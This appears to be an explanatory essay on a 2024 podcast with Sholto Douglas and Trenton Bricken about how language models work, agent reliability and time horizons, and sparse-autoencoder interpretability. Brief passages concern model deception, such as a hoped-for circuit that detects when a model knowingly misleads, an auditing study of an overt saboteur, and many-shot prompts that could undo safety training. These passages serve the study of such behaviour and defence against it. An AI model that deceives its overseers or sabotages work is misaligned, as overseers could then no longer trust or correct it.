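# Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024

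## The episode, its speakers and the basic terms

On 28 March 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation with two researchers who work on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Sholto Douglas was then working on Gemini at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Trenton Bricken was working at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on interpretability, the attempt to find out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The recording runs for three hours and twelve minutes. Patel titled it *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, with the subtitle "How to Build & Understand GPT-7's Mind", and later changed the subtitle to "How LLMs actually think".

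The three men used "GPT-7" as shorthand for a hypothetical future model far stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. Patel assumed that each generation takes about a hundred times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as the one before, so GPT-7 would take about a million times as much as GPT-4.

The guests took four positions that later evidence can test. Douglas thought people underrated long context, a model's ability to take in a very large amount of text at once. He also thought agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, mostly failed because they got single steps wrong too often. Bricken argued that researchers could break a model's internal activity into features, each of which corresponds to something the model represents. Both expected AI to speed up AI research, though Douglas thought the supply of computing power would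 limit the speedup.

Patel was a friend of both men and said he had learned most of what he knew about AI from talking with them. He still pressed them, and some of his objections were good. Confidentiality limited the conversation more than their friendship did, because neither guest could speak freely about his employer's unpublished work. When Patel asked whether training on images had made models better at other things, such as writing code, Douglas replied that he couldn't say much. Bricken remarked near the end that if a method works well, its inventors probably aren't publishing it. Listeners therefore could not check the evidence for some of their claims about the most advanced models.

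### The speakers

Douglas studied robotics and then joined the consulting firm McKinsey. He opened his cover letter by saying he wanted to learn what people do at work so he could understand how to automate it. The graduate programmes he wanted had rejected him, so he did research on his own, from ten at night until two in the morning and for at least six hours a day at weekends. An essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern convinced him that the way to solve robotics was to train much larger models. James Bradbury, then at Google, noticed the questions Douglas was asking online about how to do this on Google's chips and recruited him. As Douglas later understood it, Google hired him as an experiment in pairing someone who had a great deal of energy but no research degree with some of its best engineers.

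A year and a half later Noam Brown, a researcher known for an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, called Douglas "one of the most important people behind Gemini's success". Most of Douglas's work was on inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. He made Gemini and the system around it faster, and he advised the people who trained it on which designs would run well. So he knew first-hand how demanding long context was to run and how short computing power was. He acknowledged that he had done less research on training itself.

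Bricken came from neuroscience. He designed his own degree at Duke University and began a doctorate at Harvard, which had admitted him to apply machine learning to protein design. In his first year he wrote a paper on a different subject, *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021). It connects attention, a central operation of language models, with a theory of memory from the 1980s. The theory's circuit diagram closely resembles the wiring of the cerebellum. Bricken then worked at Berkeley with Bruno Olshausen, who in the 1990s had developed sparse coding, a way to describe a signal as the sum of a few elements from a large set. Anthropic's interpretability team had similar interests, and a chance conversation with one of its members at a conference led to a job.

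Bricken was the first-named author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, an October 2023 paper that applied sparse coding to a small language model. People on Twitter joked that he had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, and Patel opened the episode with the same joke. Bricken himself was much gloomier, and said he lost sleep over how quickly models were improving and how poorly anyone understood them.

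Both men thought that initiative and visible, excellent work count for more in hiring than credentials. One of Douglas's examples was Andy Jones, who used few resources to produce a paper on board games. After he published it, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to hire him. Both guests had still gone through the standard interviews, and their experience is a small sample biased toward success.

Both men now work at Anthropic. Douglas had moved there by May 2025, when Patel published a second conversation with the pair and introduced him as working on reinforcement learning. In October 2026 the Chinese site 虎嗅网 described him as a key technical lead at the company, in *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026). Bricken has finished his doctorate and left interpretability for Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In *Trenton Bricken*, his profile for the research training programme MATS, he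 writes that he is getting Claude to audit for misalignment automatically. He also co-wrote *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* with Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), which appeared on the team's blog in January.

### The field in March 2024

GPT-4 was a year old when the episode came out, and a handful of rivals, including Google's Gemini Ultra, had reached about the same level. Google had just announced Gemini 1.5, which could take in a million tokens, or several long books, at once. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had surprised people with a limit of 100,000 tokens.

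In 2024, agents rarely worked, and Bricken could get Claude to write little more than small modules of code for him. SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from software projects, was the best test of such work that Douglas knew of, and he judged that its tasks would take a person less than an hour. When the three men looked back in 2025, Bricken pointed out that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had not existed at the time of the first episode. People typed requests into a chat window and, as Douglas put it, copied and pasted.

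### How a model predicts the next token

All these models are transformers, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer takes some text and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. Bricken's example of an input text was "the cat sat on the".

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of the five words here would typically be one token, while a rare word such as "monosemanticity" breaks into several. Patel said a model's vocabulary has around 50,000 different tokens. The context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can process at once.

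Each token then becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Both occurrences of "the" start from the same list. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model, and the vector for each token changes on the way. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network). Each block reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. If one leaves aside some rescaling, the vector that comes out at the top is a plain sum:

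final vector = starting vector + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂ + …

Bricken compared this to a boat going down a river. The boat is the question of what comes after "the cat sat on the", and it can take on extra passengers at each side stream, which represents an attention or MLP block.

Attention is the operation by which a model draws information from earlier tokens when processing the current one. The model computes three other vectors from each token's vector, called the query, key and value. To update the last "the", it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one and uses them to average the values. Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, each called an attention head.

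Suppose, to adapt an example of Bricken's, that one head puts equal weight on the first, second and fourth tokens, "the", "cat" and "on". It then adds one third of each of their values to the stream. The next layer's queries and keys come from vectors that already contain such mixtures, so a match can depend on a combination of words, such as a cat being on something. Bricken thought people outside the research tend to overlook this. It supports his broader view that most intelligence is pattern matching, with simple associations feeding into more abstract ones.

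The MLP block handles each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons, sets the negative ones to zero or close to it, and shrinks the result back to the original size. Bricken treats this block as a longer-term memory that stores facts from training, which may not appear in the current text. One such fact might be that cats proverbially sit on mats.

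After the last layer, the model uses only the vector for the final "the". It compares this vector with a vector for each entry in the vocabulary and converts the resulting 50,000 scores into probabilities. "Mat" might get 40%, "floor" 10% and "because" a tiny fraction. The software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

Patel saw a bottleneck in that last step. A choice among 50,000 tokens carries at most about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000), far less than the vector that produced it. Douglas answered that more than the token gets through, because every later step can also use the keys and values from earlier steps. The words a model writes are therefore an incomplete record of what it computed, which is one reason to study the vectors themselves.

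The difference between weights and activations is essential to that work. Weights are the numbers fixed by training, such as those that turn a token's vector into a query or a key, and they don't change with the text. Activations are the numbers computed for one input, such as the vector at the last "the". Douglas compared weights to the connections between neurons in a brain, and activations to the neurons active at a given moment.

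### Training and use

A new model's weights start random. Pretraining gives them useful values by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The standard measure of error, the loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "mat", the loss is 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 1% and 0.7 if it gave it 50%.

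Every token in the text yields a correction of this kind, even when the model's guess was poor. Pretraining can also process a whole passage in parallel, because the model always receives the true preceding tokens rather than its own guesses. Douglas said this technique is called teacher forcing. Bricken said that without it, one early mistake could derail everything that followed.

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model produces whole answers, or whole sequences of actions, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. This gives the model much less to learn from per unit of work than pretraining does. In 2025 Bricken gave the example of a chess game in which the only feedback is whether you won. A model that never succeeds gets no useful feedback. In the 2024 episode Patel imagined an AI architecture firm that trains on a single signal, whether the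 client liked the blueprints. Douglas agreed that this could work in the limit, but the model would get no reward if no client ever liked its blueprints.

Early on, the reward for language models came mostly from people, who compared two answers and marked the better one. Douglas said in 2025 that this brings answers closer to what people want but doesn't necessarily make a model better at hard problems, partly because people are poor judges and tend to prefer longer answers. By then, rewards that a computer can check had changed the field, such as whether a mathematics answer is right or code passes its tests.

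After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Any information it needs about one company's code or an event from last week therefore has to be in the context window as text. This is why Douglas saw a million-token window as so important.

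## Context or reliability as the limit on AI agents

About six minutes into *How LLMs actually think*, Patel brought up the common explanation that AI agents had not taken off because models could not stay with a task for hours or weeks. He wondered how closely this was linked to long context windows. Douglas rejected the explanation and said agents lacked "nines of reliability". A success rate of 99% has two nines, and 99.9% has three. In his view, models got single steps wrong too often for anyone to chain many together. He said long tasks need some context, but he didn't think context had been the limit so far.

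Minutes earlier, Douglas had called long context "really underhyped". He thought a longer context window made a model much more capable, but that an agent that kept getting steps wrong would still fail, no matter how much it could read.

### What a million tokens of context adds

Douglas argued that long context solves the onboarding problem. A new employee needs time to learn a company's code, while a model with a large enough context window can take in all of it before starting work. Pichai and Hassabis announced Gemini 1.5 in *Our next-generation model* and said it could take in over 700,000 words or 30,000 lines of code. When Google's researchers hid a short passage in texts of up to a million tokens, the model found it 99% of the time.

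Finding a passage is much easier than using a whole book, and Douglas cited two better pieces of evidence from Google's technical report. One was a set of graphs of perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity fell as the context included more of a code base, up to millions of tokens, and Douglas said he would normally expect such a large improvement only from a much bigger model. The model was clearly using distant text, but some of the gain may have come from repeated names and boilerplate, and a model that predicts code better isn't necessarily better at programming.

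His other example was Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google's researchers put a grammar book in the prompt and asked Gemini to translate. Douglas said it learned the language "better than a human expert could" in a couple of months. Pichai and Hassabis claimed only that it translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores as 59.1 for Gemini and 57.0 for a linguist. The scores use ChrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts the short character sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation.

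The model led one person by two points. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) even describes the model as falling short of the human. The report used human ratings as well as ChrF, which may explain the disagreement. The comparison was also weak. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out that the original test used only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that the person, who wasn't fluent, rated both the model's Kalamang and their own. "About as well as one linguist" is a fair summary, and Douglas overstated the result.

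Aycock and colleagues also asked what the model had learned from. They separated the grammar book's explanations from its example sentences and word pairs, which make up less than a fifth of the text. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than the one Google had tested, and scored the translations with ChrF++, a variant of ChrF that also takes word order into account.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
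|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the examples. When the researchers laid them out more cleanly, with a word-by-word gloss for each sentence, the score for translating into Kalamang rose to 33.7, less than a point below the score with the whole book. The scores depended mostly on how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in the prompt. Shaw and colleagues had native speakers judge translations for Kanuri, a Central African language, and found much the same.

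Neither result means models can't use written rules. Petty and colleagues tested this directly. They invented pairs of languages, which no model could have seen in training, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the complete rules and vocabulary. With a small grammar and short sentences, GPT-5 was almost always right, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the size a real language needs. It often picked the wrong word from the vocabulary it had been given, or made one up. GPT-5 is a 2025 model and newer ones may do better, but the experiment suggests that a model can't necessarily use all of a book that fits in its context window.

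The other common doubt about long context was how much computation it requires. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples attention's computation. Douglas thought people made too much of this. The MLP blocks account for most of the computation until the text gets very long. When the model generates text, each new token adds only one set of queries, so the computation for that step grows in proportion to the length of the text.

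### In-context learning as gradient descent

Kalamang is an example of in-context learning, in which the model gets better at a task from material in the prompt while its weights stay the same. Asked how that could work, Douglas pointed to research that treats attention as a form of gradient descent. Gradient descent, the method that trains the weights, works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all of them a little in the direction that reduces the error.

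von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one attention layer can produce the same prediction as one step of this method. Suppose the prompt contains *N* examples, each with an input *xᵢ* and an output *yᵢ*, and a simple model predicts *y = wx*. Its error is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes *w* by −(η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. If *w* starts at zero, the step leaves it at (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input *x* is

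(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

Attention can compute this sum if the new input is the query, the example inputs are the keys, and the example outputs are the values. The proof requires linear attention, a simplified version that multiplies each value by its raw score and adds up the results.

If the examples are 1→2 and 2→4, the new input is 3 and η = 0.4, the first example contributes 2 × (1 × 3) = 6 and the second 4 × (2 × 3) = 24. Their sum is 30, and multiplying by η/N = 0.2 gives 6, which is correct, since the rule is doubling. The layer behaves as if it had learned *w* = 2, though no weight has changed. With η = 0.2, the prediction would be 3 after one step, 4.5 after two and 5.25 after three. In a deeper model, each further layer can act as another step.

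When von Oswald and colleagues trained small attention-only models on problems of this type, the models either arrived at the weights in the proof or made very similar predictions. Douglas at first correctly described this as *n* layers matching *n* steps. He and Bricken then blurred the difference between steps and examples. Bricken said that the error falls as the number of examples grows, and Douglas said that this fall matched the number of steps.

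Whether a large language model does anything like this is much less certain. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the small models were trained only on regression problems, whereas a language model picks up in-context learning from ordinary text. For a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, the proof would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's real matrices are nowhere near that sparse. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples also gives the same result whatever their order, but LLaMA's answers on a news-sorting task changed when the researchers shuffled eight examples. They call the equivalence "an open hypothesis". Even for regression, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023)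 argues for a different algorithm, one that also takes the curvature of the error into account. So the proof shows what attention can do, but it doesn't explain how Gemini translated Kalamang.

Bricken worried that if a prompt can in effect retrain a model, a prompt with hundreds of harmful examples might undo the training that made the model harmless. That worry applies even if the mechanism isn't actually gradient descent.

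### How errors multiply

Douglas's own explanation is that if an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | Ten steps | A hundred steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 6,931 |

Each additional nine of reliability allows an agent to complete about ten times as many steps. Patel objected that this was just the difficulty of long tasks, since a long task is one where you have to do ten or a hundred things in a row. "That is exactly the problem," Douglas replied. They still disagreed about the remedy. A longer context window alone won't enable an agent that gets 90% of its steps right to finish a hundred of them.

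The formula makes the doubtful assumptions that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. If an agent with a 90% success rate per step notices and repairs half its errors, its effective rate is 95%, and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. Errors may also cluster. An agent that misreads its instructions may get most steps wrong in that run and none in the next, so more runs succeed than the formula predicts.

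The same arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden. Bricken cited a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Suppose a test gives credit only if all five tokens of an answer are right. A model that gets each token right half the time passes 3% of the time. At 80% per token it passes 33% of the time, and at 95% it passes 77%. The early improvement barely shows in this score, but a finer measure reveals it. Patel mentioned that OpenAI had tracked GPT-4's programming by the logarithm of its pass rate, so that going from one success in a thousand to one in a hundred counted as progress. Douglas expected agents to arrive in a similar jump, once a larger model added one more nine of reliability.

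### Grading tests by the length of the task

He thought researchers had barely studied any of this. Most tests consisted of single problems, and he wanted ones that grouped tasks by whether they took minutes, hours or days and measured how often models finished each kind. SWE-bench came closest in 2024, though its tasks were short. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version, had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 93.9% on it the same year.

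A year after the episode, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built something very close to what Douglas had asked for. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that take a skilled person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. At the short end, the model picks out which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing stock trades run thirty times faster. Professionals made over 800 timed attempts, and the average time of the successful ones became the length of the task (for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it). Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted the curve

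P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It had doubled about every 207 days.

In November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so the ratio is around 600 to one, though this is rough because the task suites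 differ.

The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both look like a tenfold gain on the chart. The early part of the rise after GPT-4 was probably less impressive than it looks.

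A 50% horizon also says little about nines. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a version of Douglas's arithmetic roughly fits the data. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in human time. Success then halves with each further stretch of length *h*, as with radioactive decay:

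P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third as long as its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon a seventh as long, and its 99% horizon a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of one 40-hour week could then do about 35 minutes of work at 99% reliability. The true figure may be lower, because measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. Nobody can check the 99% figure yet. METR (2026) estimated that checking it would take around 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

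Ord noticed that a constant failure rate fits people less well than it fits agents. The human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6% success at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been better at catching their own mistakes, or the graph may just combine strong and weak testers.

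### What Douglas changed his mind about

In a second interview with Patel in May 2025, Douglas said that software agents were roughly where he had expected them to be. He said computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs through the screen, was a little behind, but he considered the lapse temporary. He forecast that within a year an agent would get through nearly a full day of a junior engineer's tasks, or work competently on its own for about two hours. The forecast held up well. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at 4 hours and 49 minutes, although the margin of error ran from under two hours to over twenty.

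Douglas also took back his explanation that agents had been limited by nines of reliability, which in retrospect he thought was probably wrong. He now blamed a lack of context, along with the difficulty of loosely defined tasks and of changes that spread over many files. He said models did well with a good feedback loop and struggled without one. Bricken disagreed and still thought the problem was nines of reliability.

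There is evidence that both context and reliability limit AI agents. Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from METR's code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents performed about as well as expected if task length is measured by the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. So a lack of background slows people down too, and an agent without it resembles a competent person who is new to the code. This fits Douglas's 2024 remarks about onboarding better than his remarks about agents.

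The failed runs support Bricken's view more. Of the 31 that the researchers examined from a version of GPT-4, 12 failed because the model kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. The same was true of 2 of the 32 failed runs from OpenAI's later o1, which were on harder tasks. Much of the progress came from agents recovering from errors, which the simple formula leaves out.

Experiments by Sinha and colleagues in 2025 connect the context and reliability explanations. They gave models the plan and all the knowledge a task required, so the models only had to execute it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that models that answered directly made more errors per step once they had already made some. Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate even at the hundredth turn when it reasoned before answering. An agent's context fills up with its own work, including its mistakes, so a long context can itself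 make the agent less reliable. Telling a model to check its work doesn't always help, because models sometimes change correct answers to wrong ones.

Douglas's point about feedback has held up best. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on these than on coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests for AI models, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

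## Whether features and circuits can explain a model

Bricken's job was to explain what happens inside a model, whereas translation scores and time horizons measure it from the outside. He was optimistic partly because he thought intelligence was mostly association. A memory that returns B when given A, C when given B, and so on can recite the whole alphabet through simple lookups. Patel asked how this could account for Sherlock Holmes, who deduces the culprit from somebody's tattoo and what is on the wall. Bricken thought deduction was a higher level of association. Holmes keeps many clues in mind, compares them, and uses each result to decide what to look up next.

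If that is right, researchers should be able to break even superhuman behaviour into steps they can follow, with or without an explanation from the model. Borrowing an example from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Bricken said that a chess player who makes a superhuman move should be able to explain it afterwards.

This argument is weaker than it sounds. Bricken also mentioned that two simple operations on vectors, adding them and binding them in pairs, are enough to carry out any computation, so calling intelligence "association" rules out very little. Every computer program breaks down into simple logical operations, but a list of a billion of them wouldn't help anyone understand the program. To explain a model, features and circuits have to be large enough and few enough for a person to follow, and only experiments can show whether they are.

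### More features than dimensions

Individual neurons are hard to interpret, although they are the obvious pieces to start with. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They look instead for features, which they treat as directions in the model's activations. Bricken admitted on the podcast that his definition of a feature was close to circular.

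The leading explanation for the muddled neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn to do this. For example, a network can store three features in a plane by giving them directions 120° apart. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored point and that feature's direction, then sets negative results to zero. Directions 120° apart have a dot product of −0.5, so each active feature subtracts half its strength from the other two readings.

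| Active features | Readings for A, B, C | After cutting off negatives |
|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly. With two active at once, it gets the strengths wrong or loses the weaker feature, and with all three it recovers none of them. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active. If each of the three is active half the time, 57% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, compared with only 1% if each is active 1% of the time. Features in language are plausibly sparse, since most text isn't Korean or a web request.

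When Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on features that were always active, the networks represented only the most important ones. When the features were active less often, the networks represented more of them. Higher-dimensional spaces can hold far more features, because many more directions can be almost perpendicular to each other. The data were synthetic, though, and the paper calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

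Bricken misspoke about this result when he said that superposition lets a model pack in more features "than it has parameters". Elhage and colleagues claim only that a model can have more features than dimensions. The network in the example has two dimensions and nine parameters (six weights to place the features and three biases), so it has more parameters than features. Bricken then argued that language models are "dramatically underparameterized" for the task of predicting the internet, and that larger ones learn more from the same data because they have room for cleaner representations. The toy networks don't show this, though it may be true.

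### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In the example we know the three directions. In a real model, researchers have only the activations and have to work out both the directions and how active each one is. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that applies sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, to a model's activations. For an activation vector *x*, the encoder computes the strength of every feature:

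f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, and b_d and bₑ are learned offsets. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features' directions, d₁, d₂ and so on:

x̂ = b_d + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers, including the directions, to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder uses a feature only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, but label them after training.

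Bricken and colleagues applied this to a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features each on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one set of 4,096 features most closely. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the tokens on which one of these features is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. One of the researchers scored the interpretability of a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

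They also fed the reconstruction into the rest of the model in place of the real activations. This preserved 79% of the MLP block's contribution to predicting the next token with 4,096 features, and 94.5% with 131,072. Some features had no clear meaning, so these percentages don't measure how much of the block anyone understands.

The best example of a surprise came from Base64, a way to write computer data as a string of letters, digits and two symbols. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for Base64, and the one with 4,096 had three. One was mostly active on letters and another on digits. The third, which nobody would have thought to look for, puzzled the team until somebody noticed that it responded to strings that decode into ordinary text.

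Bricken and colleagues use the term feature splitting for what happens when an autoencoder with more capacity divides a broad feature into narrower ones. On the podcast, Bricken gave the example of a bird feature that splits into ravens, eagles and sparrows. He hoped to use splitting to save computation. To check whether a model represents anthrax, researchers could first find a broad biology feature and then search in detail only around it. Douglas worried that anthrax might turn up under coffee cans instead. That would have surprised Bricken, and his own paper partly supports him, because related features do point in similar directions. But he and his colleagues also found that features can merge, so they don't form a neat tree, and a search that follows one branch could miss something.

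### Circuits and the plan for GPT-7

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from one to another. For that, researchers look for circuits, sets of connected features or model components that together carry out a computation. Bricken's simplest case was the induction head, which needs two layers. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later another "Mr". In the first layer, an attention head adds to the vector for "Dursley" the information that "Mr" came before it. In the second layer, a head at the later "Mr" searches for a token with that mark, finds "Dursley" and copies it as the prediction. (Bricken's own sentence began "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley", where this rule would predict "and".)

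Patel objected that this isn't reasoning. Bricken replied that chaining many such circuits together produces reasoning. He also described a more elaborate circuit that completes "Mary and Jim went to the store, Jim gave the object to" with "Mary". If researchers disable it, other attention heads perform the same function.

Patel then asked what would make Bricken approve the release of GPT-7. Bricken said he would need much more progress to be comfortable with it. Ideally his team would find a circuit that becomes active when the model knows it isn't telling the whole truth. He wanted the circuit to respond to malicious deception, but not when the model considers what a professor thinks in order to improve an email, or recognises that somebody in a story has lied. Douglas thought the team could then disable the circuit and run a battery of tests to see whether the deception came back.

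Patel's objections to this plan were good:

- The model may have several circuits for deception, and researchers may find only one.
- Somebody has to label examples as deceptive or honest, and may label them wrongly, especially if the model's output is too advanced to follow.
- The dangerous behaviour may not correspond to any concept that people have.

On redundancy, Bricken said that researchers can run the same input through a model as often as they like and disable any part of it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, so careful work should reveal the backups too. For labels, he relied on other models. A person had labelled one feature as responding to Latin words, and a model identified the words as Latin names for plants. He said less about alien concepts. In his view, an unfamiliar feature that suddenly becomes active is a warning even if nobody understands it, and a coarser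 description might make sense of it. But a warning that nobody can interpret is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, and the hope of finding a coarser description depends on the association thesis.

### What would count against features

Patel also asked what discovery would convince Bricken that features were the wrong way to think about models. Bricken said it would count against features if strengthening one, such as a feature for marriage, didn't change the output to match. It would also count against them if they only grouped similar data and predicted nothing, or if representations formed a continuous surface (a manifold) instead of separate features.

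The evidence since then favours him on changing the output. Two months after the episode, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling to the public. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features. When they kept a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge switched on, the model claimed to be the bridge. Bricken recalled in the 2025 interview with Patel that it might tell people who asked about chocolate chip cookies to eat them on the bridge. The features also responded to images, though the autoencoder had been trained only on text, and one feature was active on both insecure code and a browser's warning about an unsafe website. Steering shows that features affect what a large model does, but not that a feature's label is complete. A feature can produce talk of the bridge and also have other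 effects that nobody has looked for.

It is harder to tell whether features merely group similar data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), published two months before the episode, describes experiments on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The features matched different ways to draw each digit, and the researchers couldn't rule out the features "just being clusters of similar data points". They could reconstruct the activations well only by using about as many features as there were images, or by letting many features be active at once.

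Language models gave better results. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled their model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the result. This produced features for single words but little else that made sense, so the richer features must reflect something the model had learned. They also trained a second model from a different random start. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But they had trained both models on the same text, which may explain some of that agreement.

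The most damaging result came in a March 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property chosen in advance, did almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests it hadn't been trained on. Classifiers that used a few sparse-autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The autoencoder had lost information needed to detect them, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

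The best reply is in the title of a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. If you already know you want to detect harmful requests, it is better to train a detector for them. An autoencoder is useful when you don't know what to look for, as with the third Base64 feature. I find this a convincing defence of the method, but accepting it means giving up part of Bricken's plan, because deception is a concept we already know.

 

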